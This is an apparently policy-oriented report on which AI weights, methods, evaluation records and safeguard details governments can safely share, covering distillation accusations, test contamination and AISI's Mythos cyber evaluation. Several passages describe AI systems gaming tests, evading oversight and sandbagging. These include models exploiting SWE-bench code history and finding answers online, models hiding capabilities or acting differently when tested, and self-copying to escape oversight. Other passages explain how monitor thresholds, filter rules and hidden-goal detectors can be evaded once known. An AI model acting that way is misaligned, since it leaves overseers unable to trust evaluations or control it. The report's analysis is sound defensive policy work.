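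This makes conversation the most likely way for methods to leak from a research exchange. At the workshop behind the 2026 report, 20 specialists in AI and security ranked human intelligence above every other threat. They worried about spies and about employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. Reviewing documents before a joint workshop does not control what people say when they answer questions over coffee, so speakers need to know beforehand which subjects they can't discuss.

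RAND points out that developers often scrape training text from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can gather much of the same material. It is harder to copy a developer's decisions about which pages to discard, how to remove duplicates and how much artificial text to add, and these decisions can change a model's performance considerably. In safety exchanges, researchers can often say that a developer removed a category of dangerous material without giving the filter's settings or the full data mixture.

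#### What the recipient can do with a method

A training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to follow it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this point but add that a recipient who cannot use a method might pass it on or sell it. A small government institute without a large computing cluster therefore gains little from an efficient training method, and the main danger is that someone else will obtain it from the institute.

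A shortage of chips can make a skilled rival more interested in methods that save computing power. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes leaked comments to investors in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. A method that cut the computing requirement by two thirds would be very useful to a developer in that position. It would not make up for the whole shortage Liang described, but it would make smaller projects feasible. An official should be most careful with efficiency methods when the recipient has good engineers and too few chips.

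The case for sharing methods is stronger than the case for sharing weights. Some methods give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks before others find them, so keeping them secret achieves very little. Other methods make models safer as well as more capable, or help in a field such as medicine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question of whether to spread general improvements "highly contested" and decline to answer it.

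Secrecy also hinders international research early on. To protect methods from the most capable states, a developer might have to confine work to isolated buildings, restrict travel and ban remote work. The experts at the workshop broadly agreed that such measures would be costly and that stopping strong attackers would require them, but disagreed about whether protecting any given organisation's methods was worth the disruption. A country that applied the strictest rules to every method would prevent its researchers from having most of the exchanges that safety work depends on, so the list of protected methods should be short.

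### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights or methods. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The developer writes questions that cover the skill it wants, collects the teacher's answers, discards the poor ones, and trains the student to give similar answers. The student gains part of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the original cost. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

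Distillation is a pure case of the aggregation effect, because a single answer is almost useless for training another model but a few million answers can form a training set. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bénin Web TV (2026). That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer might reach, so only someone who could see the accounts together would notice the campaign.

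Reasoning traces are more sensitive than plain answers because they contain the steps a model writes out to reach an answer. A student model trained on them can imitate every step instead of just the result. In October 2026, researchers said that access to these traces could make distilling a rival model cheaper (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

#### The accusation of September 2026

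On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through resellers that hid where requests came from, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and extracted reasoning as well as answers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say that these campaigns broke the American companies' terms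 of use and were the core of the six firms' development strategy.

China rejects the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy, called them a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The companies did not immediately respond to Shepard's requests for comment. China has also called the claims "groundless" and credited its progress to technological self-reliance (dpa-AFX, 2026, *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities*). No court has ruled on the accusations.

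The agencies' account is unusually specific, so parts of it can be checked. They say, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Their dates for DeepSeek seem inconsistent. They write that it distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy, and it does not refute the accusation, but it is a reason not to treat every claim in the advisory as settled.

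Even if the companies did all of this, it is unclear how much they gained. The agencies claim that distillation brings large savings in time and money, but Transformer noted in July 2026 that outsiders didn't know how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. An official can reasonably treat bulk outputs as sensitive simply because they can be used for distillation, without deciding how much distillation explains China's progress.

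#### What this means for test records

Safety tests produce the material that distillation uses. An institute that runs thousands of questions through an unreleased model accumulates an archive of questions, answers and often reasoning traces. Sending the whole archive to a foreign partner gives them a small training set along with the findings. The archive will usually be tiny beside the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that small, carefully chosen datasets can greatly improve a model's reliability in a narrow field. A few thousand successful transcripts about breaking into computers therefore deserve more care than the same number of general conversations.

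Withholding every trace would damage the research, however. When an evaluation tests whether a model deceives its testers, the trace may be the best evidence, and a partner who sees only a score cannot check the interpretation. A few dozen traces chosen to show the behaviour will let the partner check it and would be of little use for training. The institute should also keep a running total of the traces it has sent, since ten small samples could add up to the archive it refused to share.

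The defences against distillation can also hinder safety research. The agencies advise American companies to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and to alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A foreign institute that opens an account and runs a large automated test may look just like a distiller. It could then receive deliberately degraded answers and publish a wrong result about the model. dpa-AFX reports that officials acknowledged that switching suspected distillers to weaker models poses a similar risk to legitimate users. Institutes can reduce the risk by telling the developer about a test in advance.

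George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group suggests that future US-China meetings could discuss distillation (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). An American delegation would then have to decide how much to reveal about how it detects distillation, because a description precise enough to prove that distillation occurred could also show a distiller how to avoid detection.

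### When the weights are already public

Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight". Many other models are on sale while their weights stay secret, so an official should check whether a released model's weights are public before relaxing any restriction.

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of weights that are already public. An institute can share the file with any partner without adding to the danger, if the law allows it. It can usually also share the architecture, which anyone can examine, and the model's ordinary outputs, which anyone can produce. The three reasons for withholding weights were about whether to publish them, so they no longer apply, but the harm they describe remains. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are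 "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

Public weights also help cross-border work, because researchers in rival countries can run the same experiment on the same file without exchanging secrets or asking a company for permission. They can help defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models in its investigation. Their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights and argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, but Hugging Face's experience is an example of the benefit they describe.

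Developers who publish a model's weights often withhold the training code, data recipes and training records, which would still help a rival build the next model. These materials keep their previous classification, adjusted for whatever the weights reveal. How long they are worth keeping secret also depends on how soon open models match the best closed ones.

Publishing a model's weights makes some other information more sensitive. Methods that improve a finished model, such as further training or software that lets it use tools, are often cheap to apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen public models without paying for full training. An unpublished method for making a model better at designing weapons is useless to most people while the model's weights are secret, but it may be the only thing they lack once the weights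 are public.

Testers can create a new secret in the same way. Suppose an institute retrains a public model on hacking tasks to see how dangerous it could become. The retrained weights are not public, and they contain the hacking ability the institute wanted to measure. The institute should classify them as the weights of an unreleased model, even though the original model is public.

The change may also be far easier to copy and remove than a full model. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights as they are and stores the changes as pairs of much smaller tables. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers, a typical change might need two tables of 10,000 by 16, or 320,000 numbers in total, which is 0.32 per cent of the original. If the same proportion held throughout the 1.05-terabyte model, the changes would fill about 3.4 gigabytes, and the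 link that needed 2.3 hours to transfer the whole model would transfer them in 27 seconds. Anyone who obtained them could then add them to the public file to recreate the dangerous version.

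## Evaluation results and evaluation methods

Testers who retrain a public model create new weights that need protection. Most testing instead produces material such as scores, question sets, prompts and logs, and people often call all of it "evaluation results". A government that agrees to exchange results may therefore have promised anything from a one-page summary to a large set of transcripts.

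### The five parts

An official can classify five parts of an evaluation separately: the conclusion, the score, the test items, the elicitation settings and the transcripts. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide by NAAIMES, the international network of AI institutes.

An evaluation's conclusion is a statement in words, for instance that a model can break into a small, poorly defended network without human help. A rival who reads it learns that the capability exists and who has it. This harm, capabilities disclosure, is greatest when the rival did not know that any model could do this. The conclusion gives almost no help in building the model.

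A score adds information about how well and how often a model performs a task. An outsider can learn little from a score of 73 per cent on a private test without knowing how hard the questions are. The score is more informative when reported alongside the score of a model the outsider can buy and try, or the time a human expert would need to answer the questions.

A series of scores also shows how quickly models are improving. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated internally that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave both figures in May, by which time two newer models had substantially exceeded both trends. A rival that obtained a similar estimate for another country's unreleased models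 could use it to plan its own spending.

Test items are the individual questions or tasks and the materials testers use to grade the answers. A multiple-choice test has an answer key, while an open-ended test often has a rubric, written with help from experts in the field, that lists what a response must contain to reach each level. The rubric may be the most sensitive part, because a good rubric for a dangerous task comes close to describing a correct answer. A rival who reads it gains some of the experts' knowledge, which is a form of proliferation. Training a model on the items can also invalidate the test.

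A rival that sees the elicitation settings, such as the prompts, tools and computing budget, learns how to get more out of its own model. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and how each change affected the results. This is good scientific practice, but the resulting document resembles a developer's training records because it shows what works and what doesn't.

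Transcripts are the full logs of a test, including the testers' inputs, the model's replies, and its actions in the test environment. If another model graded the answers, its logs are included too. A transcript usually contains the question and the prompt, and if the model succeeded at a dangerous task, it also contains a worked solution. Transcripts in bulk can also be used for distillation. A transcript is therefore at least as sensitive as the most sensitive thing in it.

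| Part | What a rival learns | Main harm | Starting point for a friendly institute, once the model is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | That a capability exists, and who has it | Capabilities disclosure | Share |
| Score | How strong the capability is, and with several scores how fast it is growing | Capabilities disclosure | Usually share |
| Test items | What experts consider a correct answer; what to train for | Proliferation; a spoiled test | Share a few harmless examples; withhold the rest |
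| Elicitation settings | How to improve its own model | Proliferation | Share general principles; decide on details case by case |
| Transcripts | Most of the above, with worked solutions | All of the above, and distillation | Share a small, checked sample |

The last column is this report's judgement. Thurnherr puts test results and detailed methods in the case-by-case tier as whole categories, but most of their parts can be given a firmer answer when considered separately. Before the model's release, the case for withholding is stronger in every row.

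### Why a method can be more sensitive than a score

Evaluation methods can be reused on later models, including a rival's, while a score describes only one model at one time. Elicitation methods also raise performance directly, as the instruction to "think step by step" did.

The distinction between sharing a score and sharing the method behind it matters more as tests improve. NAAIMES warns that testers who elicit poorly may underestimate what a model can do, so a conscientious institute looks for the strongest elicitation settings it can find. In doing so, it may learn more about how to get dangerous work out of a model than most of that model's users know. The institute can keep this knowledge private by sharing only the score.

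A test can also serve as a training target. To improve a skill, a developer needs to know whether each change has helped. For a dangerous skill this can be the hard part, because few experts can judge the results and trying them out in the real world would be reckless or criminal. A good test gives the developer another way to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues mention this risk only briefly, but it grows with several qualities that testers value. Automatic grading makes it easy to check every change, and partial credit lets a developer see progress long before the model completes a task.

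Training models to do well on a test can be useful if the test measures a desirable skill. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers chase high scores on challenging tests, and that safety researchers could take advantage of this. If a rival trains its models to do well on a shared test for false or biased content, everyone may benefit, although the test becomes less reliable as a measure.

There is also a strong case for sharing methods with partners, because a score can mislead if its settings are unknown. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, with internet access while they ran it without. Two governments comparing such scores could mistake a difference in set-up for a difference between models.

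In another case, someone discovered that models attempting SWE-bench tasks could exploit the saved history of the code they were working on. Because transcripts of the attempts were public, outsiders could go back and check how far this had affected the published rankings, which they could not have done from the scores alone.

Withholding test settings from an ally can be dangerous too. If the ally's testers use weak prompts, they may decide that a model is harmless and let hospitals or power companies rely on that judgement. When an evaluator cannot share all its full transcripts, CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or describing how the evaluator configured the test and looked for cheating. An institute might also give an ally the prompts for the one capability that the ally needs to check.

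### How leaked items spoil a test

A test of ability works only if the model hasn't seen the answers. Contamination, where the model has seen them, can happen because test items posted online end up in a developer's training data or because the model finds the answers on the internet during the test.

NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that models went online to find walkthroughs and answers for capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text. For one set of puzzles, CAISI had not told the models that this was against the rules. CAISI has since decided to run its coding tests entirely offline and to restrict internet access in its hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites.

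Contamination through training is harder to catch, because the model leaves no record of lookups. Its effect grows with the share of items that have leaked. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the items without having seen them, a share *f* has leaked, and the model answers every leaked item correctly. Its score is then *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. If it can solve 40 per cent and a quarter of the items have leaked, it scores 55 per cent. A government that had set its limit at 50 per cent would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed it.

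In that example, contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which leads to an unnecessary restriction. Contamination is worse in a test of good behaviour, because it makes a model look safer than it is. A developer could also hide a capability by training a model to fail the leaked items. This would matter a great deal if two rivals agreed on a limit and tested each other's models against it.

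Test questions can need protection even when nothing in them is dangerous. A set of ordinary chemistry questions would not help a weapons programme, but publishing it could still waste months of its writers' work. An official should ask separately whether the content could help someone do harm and whether a leak would spoil the test. The two answers can favour different recipients. A foreign institute that never trains models is a fairly safe recipient for harmless questions, while a friendly AI company may not be.

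NAAIMES recommends keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce contamination. NIST has built a programme on this idea. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes tests in fields such as genomics and quantum science for which NIST withholds the data from developers. For written solutions, CAISI suggests the smaller step of sending them only on request. Even running a test carries some risk, because questions sent to a company's service reach its computers. NAAIMES says data retention varies by provider.

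The same guide's rule for dividing up test items can also help the institute decide which ones to share. Testers should use two to five items to explore, roughly 70 to 80 per cent to tune their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. A set of 200 items might split into 5, 150 and 45. If a partner asks for examples, the institute should share the 5 first, since they don't count towards the reported score, and the 45 last, if at all. Sharing the 150 also carries a risk, because a model trained on a test's format may score higher on the whole test.

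Withholding some test items also makes a leak easier to detect. Suppose an institute has shared 100 items and withheld 100 that are equally hard. A new model solves 70 of the shared items and 50 of the withheld ones. The 20-percentage-point gap is about three times its standard error of 6.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone probably trained the model on the shared items.

Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from correcting a wrong answer key or pointing out an ambiguous question. An institute that shares a private test with one or two careful partners gets some of that scrutiny without putting the items online.

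### Offensive capabilities and escape from oversight

Guest and Williams contrast tests of offensive capabilities with tests of what they call evasive capabilities, which would help a system escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer does not control. They consider offensive tests riskier to share with a rival because the methods often strengthen a skill the rival could use as a weapon.

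The benefits of sharing evaluation methods also depend on what the methods test for. Guest and Williams presume that few developers would knowingly build or release a dangerous system. A rival that learns to recognise a system that might escape is therefore less likely to cause an accident, which makes other countries safer too. But a country may prefer its rival to be bad at testing offensive capabilities, because a government that cannot measure its own AI weapons will find it harder to plan their use.

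Guest and Williams have reservations about their own distinction. Details of tests for evasive behaviour might make it easier to build systems that evade oversight, though it is unclear why a rival would want one. The methods can also have wider uses. Their example is METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems act on their own. It has worked on testing whether a system could copy itself and keep running without help. Anyone trying to build a better AI agent for any purpose might learn from such a test.

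Tests for evasion can also disclose capabilities. Some methods suit only certain model architectures, so discussing one may reveal which architecture a developer uses. Others are relevant only once a model has reached a certain level of capability, so an expert who explains how to test for very advanced evasion implies that they have a model that needs the test.

Sharing even offensive tests might improve national security if a rival seemed likely to cause an accident and unlikely to use AI as a weapon. Guest and Williams do not estimate how often this would be the case.

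The distinction is still a good starting point, but an official should apply it to the skill that the method strengthens, not to the test's title. A system may have to break into someone else's server before it can copy itself there, so an evasive test that draws out hacking skill belongs with the offensive tests. A cautious official would also group an evasive test with the offensive ones if it makes a model much better at completing long tasks alone. A test of whether a model lies to its overseers about its goals is a much better candidate for sharing.

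Publishing an evasive test is riskier in one respect than explaining it to a rival, because future models may train on the exact scenarios and recognise them. Models may behave differently when the input suggests a test, and NAAIMES points out that a model can be aware of being tested without mentioning it. Two rival governments could therefore discuss the method in detail and still have good reason to keep the scenarios off the internet.

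### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member companies develop advanced AI, has issued guidance on what to report from tests of AI models' biological knowledge. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information from these tests into three tiers. By default, information reaches a wider audience only if there is high confidence that it will not help someone do harm or draw attention to a dangerous idea. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), regular meetings with biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies informed the guidance.

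Tier 1 is for the public. It covers the research question, the scientific field, the general design of the test, the background of any human participants, the models tested, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. Developers should report methods and results for public benchmarks in full. For private tests, they should summarise the findings, including the model's accuracy and the general level of risk before and after safeguards. A report on a benchmark should also include one example question, without hazardous details such as the name of a virus.

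Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers, other developers and important suppliers. In this tier, the Forum includes detailed methods, detailed interpretations of results, and elicitation techniques, which it calls "model enhancements". It also includes complete threat models, which describe how someone might use AI to cause a particular harm. Complete threat models for the most severe threats should stay mostly private, even within a trusted network.

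Tier 3 is for the few parties who need the information to make a decision or to protect the model, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency. It covers specific vulnerabilities, the training data that made a model better at a biology benchmark, and private test datasets. Details of a vulnerability can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it. The Forum also accepts that evaluators may sometimes share private test datasets with a trusted network to help with safety assessments.

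The experts disagreed about whether developers should publicly disclose their elicitation techniques. Many wanted them to, but there was too little consensus to put the techniques in Tier 1. The Forum suggests that developers could instead publish less specific facts, such as how many hours testers spent improving the model's performance, or the general principle they used, such as giving it tools. The same compromise could work between governments. A partner who knows that testers spent 500 hours on a model can judge how seriously to take a low score without learning how to raise it.

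For about half the entries, the right tier may depend on what the test finds. Some of the experts wanted more openness when a developer claims a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

This rule makes sense for each report, but a rival who knows it can take an unusually short report as a sign that the testers found something. An institute could reduce this problem by deciding how much to publish before it sees any results. NAAIMES already considers it best practice for testers to approve their experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model, and they could settle the level of detail at the same time. They would still have to depart from the plan if they found something too dangerous to publish.

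The tiers need two additions before an official can use them across borders. They do not distinguish between domestic and foreign agencies, so someone has to decide whether a foreign institute belongs in the trusted network. They also mix public safety with commercial interests. The Forum gives both misuse and "proprietary concerns" as reasons for keeping training data private. An official should ask a developer which reason applies, because a confidentiality agreement may be enough to protect a trade secret but does not reduce the danger of hazardous data.

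*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological misuse. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. If one developer has judged a kind of detail safe to publish, a developer that omits it should be able to explain why.

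### What AISI published about Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a government report on a very sensitive subject. The hacking skill of this Anthropic model helped revive the US-China talks. AISI gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, which test separate skills, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that it had to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take human experts about 20 hours. The table sorts the report's contents into the five parts.

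| Part | What AISI published | What the report left out |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once it has access; AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones | Nothing obvious |
| Score | 73 per cent on expert-level challenges; 3 of 10 attempts completed "The Last Ones", with an average of 22 steps; no success on a second range; results for other models | Which version of the model AISI tested; results for individual challenges |
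| Test items | The types of task, the number of steps in the range, and the defences it lacked | The challenges, their solutions and the files for the range |
| Elicitation settings | The number of attempts and the limit on tokens | The prompts, the software and tools around the model, and whether its safeguards were on |
| Transcripts | None | All |

A rival learned from this report that an American model could carry out a long attack without human help, but learned less about how reliably it could do so. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 60 per cent for its true success rate. The comparison with other models is more informative, because a rival with access to Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, can use its average of 16 steps as a reference point for Mythos Preview's 22.

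Publishing the conclusion was useful because AISI could cite it as evidence when urging organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. Disclosing the evaluation's limits was also useful. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Without those facts, a reader could easily have concluded that no company network was safe.

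AISI also disclosed that the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, a fact about elicitation that an attacker could use. But this is the kind of general principle that the Forum would allow in public, and AISI had already written about the effect elsewhere. Defenders also need to know it, because it means the model can do better than its measured score. The prompts and tools would have given an attacker much more practical help, and the report's readers did not need them to act on its advice.

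The omission that is hardest to justify is the model version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April. In May, AISI published results for a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range in 3 of 10. Readers can't tell how fast the model improved without knowing which version produced each score. A label such as "early" or "April" would have revealed little to a rival. NAAIMES's guide, published three months after AISI's first report, tells evaluators to record the model version with their logs but does not require them to publish it.

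Information left out of one report may be published in another. AISI's report directs readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of the range "The Last Ones". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) later summarised the range's purpose, the grouping of its steps into nine milestones and the general type of software through which the models worked. An official should check these publications before refusing a request for an outline of the range. They should also check them before sending any unpublished details, because the recipient can combine those details with what is already published.

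## Safety methods and safeguards

When a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, its developer can retrain it to refuse, put a filter in front of it, or monitor its use more closely. Countries have good reason to share such methods, but some also make models more useful or powerful, and some are easier to defeat once attackers know the details. An official should therefore check each method for both risks.

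### Two tests for a method

The first question is whether a safety method also makes models more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) named such side effects "capability externalities" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They point out that safety and capability often grow together. An agent that understands the world better can do more, but it may also cause less accidental harm. Making a model more truthful can also make it more capable. They therefore want researchers to report a method's effects on both safety and capabilities. As a further precaution, they suggest that safety research avoid general capability gains altogether.

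A tester can look for such gains by comparing a model's scores on ordinary ability tests with and without the method, but this will miss part of the effect. Guest and Williams distinguish between methods that make a system fundamentally more capable and methods that only make it easier to steer, and easier steering may not show up in test scores at all.

*Safetywashing* (2024) describes a related check of whether models' scores on a safety benchmark rise with their general capabilities. If the two are highly correlated, the property the benchmark measures will probably improve as models become more capable, even if today's models struggle with it. A rival would then get much of the property just by building better models, so sharing a method for improving it gives away less than it seems to. But the check applies to the property, and a particular method may still improve it without raising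 general capabilities.

The second test, which comes from computer security, is whether a safeguard still works when attackers know its design. The US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which banks rely on worldwide, through a public competition, and anyone can read how it works. Knowing the design is of little use to a thief without the key. Many AI safeguards have nothing like a key. For example, if a filter blocks requests that contain certain words, someone who knows the words can rephrase the request.

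The recipients of concern also differ between the two tests. A method that strengthens models is most dangerous in the hands of a rival with good engineers and plenty of computing power. The details of a filter are dangerous in the hands of anyone with an account, so a friendly institute with poor security could do as much damage as a hostile one.

### Five methods

Training on human feedback does badly on the first test, as some researchers who work on it for safety reasons concede. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialists' feedback, aims to improve reward modelling, in which a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer. The paper does not claim to advance any applied task directly, but it acknowledges that better reward modelling might reduce the expertise needed to train a model, and so let more people use advanced systems for antisocial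 purposes. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that the technique works for any set of values, so a developer can use it to train a model towards freedom and equality or towards Chinese Communist Party ideology.

Human-feedback training does better on the second test. Bucknall and colleagues note that models trained this way can still be jailbroken, meaning that a user's prompt can get them to ignore their restrictions. But a user can find such prompts by trying them on the model, without knowing how the developer collected its ratings. The basic method has been public for years, so the classification decision is about unpublished refinements.

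Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its answers. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which describes one such approach, rates itself as contributing mainly to transparency and control. As with human feedback, more control benefits the model's owner as well as the public. The paper also warns that developers or countries may race harder if people worry less about AI systems deceiving them. Both this paper's rating and the one in *The Expertise Problem* are researchers' assessments of their own work. They show which side effects specialists consider plausible, but not how large those effects are.

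Knowing how interpretability works in general does little to help a developer defeat it. But if two countries agreed to check each other's models for signs of hidden goals, a developer who had the exact detector could train a model not to set it off. The countries could share the research and still keep the final detector private.

Anomaly detection rarely makes a model more useful, and Guest and Williams point out that it can even hinder its use through false alarms and delays while the system checks something unusual. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, a service with ten million requests a day would have about 10,000 false alarms daily.

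Some details of a safeguard need protection, which is easy to overlook because Guest and Williams asked about proliferation and capabilities disclosure. Suppose a monitor flags every account that sends more than 500 requests an hour. Any attacker could guess that the developer watches for heavy use, but one who knows the threshold can avoid being flagged by sending 499 requests an hour from each of several accounts.

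Multi-agent safety studies what happens when AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between fairly simple algorithms disrupted financial markets. Writing in 2024, Guest and Williams considered this area especially suitable for cooperation between the United States and China, because the systems involved in a failure may belong to many different owners, none of whom can fix the problem alone. They also expected little capability gain, since the research improves how systems interact and changes each system little. This second argument is weaker for developers who now run many agents as a team, because a method that stops agents from interfering with one another could also help the team get more done.

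Disclosure usually helps multi-agent safety, because a rule about which system gives way to another works only if both know and follow it. One exception would be a trading system that always withdrew from the market at a certain signal, since a competitor who knew the signal could send it on purpose.

Misuse filters block harmful requests or answers, so they seldom make a model more capable. However, they are the easiest of the five methods to defeat with inside knowledge. An attacker who knows the exact rules can avoid triggering them, and the examples used to train a filter may themselves contain dangerous requests. A filter's general design and overall error rate reveal much less. Prompts known to get past a filter need the stricter treatment given to other vulnerabilities. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly test monitoring and control systems without the risks of testing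 the models directly.

Filters also raise a political problem. Guest and Williams note that the Chinese government requires generative AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", and few Americans would consider a request that conflicts with those values to be misuse. A technique that blocks questions about biological weapons might block political criticism just as well. Before sharing such a technique, an official should ask what the recipient would use it to block.

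The table gives a starting point for each method when the recipient is a rival. The answers on capability mostly follow Guest and Williams, while the answers on defeat are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Does it make models more useful or powerful? | Does knowing it make it easier to defeat? | Starting point with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Yes, by making them easier to steer | Very little | Discuss published work; withhold unpublished refinements |
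| Interpretability | Sometimes, through better control and possibly more efficient designs | Only if it reveals a particular detector | Case by case |
| Anomaly detection | Hardly ever | Yes, if it reveals the signals or limits in use | Share the method; withhold the settings |
| Multi-agent safety | Little for a single system; perhaps more for a team | Usually not | Share, after checking for gains in teamwork |
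| Misuse filters | Hardly ever | Yes, if it reveals the rules or training examples | Share general design if the recipient's use is acceptable; withhold the rest |

The official can relax the restrictions in the first two rows more than the others for a friendly institute. It may do no harm if an ally uses a better training method, but leaked filter rules are just as useful to an attacker when they come from an ally as when they come from anyone else.

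### Has interpretability made models more efficient?

The RAND commentary reports that interpretability discoveries have "in a few cases" inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems, and that these changes made the systems more efficient but no safer. Such efficiency gains would be an especially awkward side effect for the United States because they would help the Chinese companies that American export controls are meant to hold back.

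The commentary does not name any of these cases, but Guest and Williams point to one in a footnote. They write that interpretability research done for safety "seems to have contributed" to increasing models' context length, the amount of text a model can work with at once. They cite *Hyena Hierarchy*, which presents an architecture for long inputs, and *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of interpretability research.

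This is fairly weak evidence for a claim that could put a whole field off limits. "Contributed" may mean that the research supplied the central idea or merely suggested a useful experiment. Guest and Williams do not estimate how much of the improvement came from interpretability, or say whether the designers would have made it anyway. The two works may also refer to the same example, in which case they do not independently confirm the claim.

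The example is better evidence that the side effect is possible than that it is common. It also concerns published research, so keeping interpretability off the agenda of a US-China workshop would not have stopped a Chinese engineer from reading about Hyena.

An official can decide how to handle a finding by looking at what it explains. If it shows which part of an architecture does a certain job, a designer may be able to replace that part with a more efficient one, so the finding deserves a check by someone who designs models. If it shows that one model's reasoning differs from the explanation it gives users, it is harder to see how anyone would use it to build a more efficient model. Such a finding can usually go to a partner once any details of the model itself have been removed.

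### What developers publish

Whether a method is worth withholding depends partly on how much developers have already published. Their published work is widely cited. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five companies with six leading American universities and found that Google DeepMind's 969 papers on generative AI had 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than the leading universities.

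The same study found some evidence that the amount of published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. It cites Heikkilä and Morris, who suggest that the company may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. However, a one-year fall could have other causes, such as publication delays, and the figures cover AI research in general, so they do not show that developers have become more secretive about safety.

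*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compared companies' public records with their promises to the US government. It gave Anthropic credit for reporting tests for catastrophic harms, such as hacking and autonomous replication, and for describing its research directions, which include interpretability and ways to supervise more capable systems. But it found no relevant evidence that Anthropic shared information with other companies. A review of public records could easily miss private exchanges, and the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biology allow for trusted networks that include other developers.

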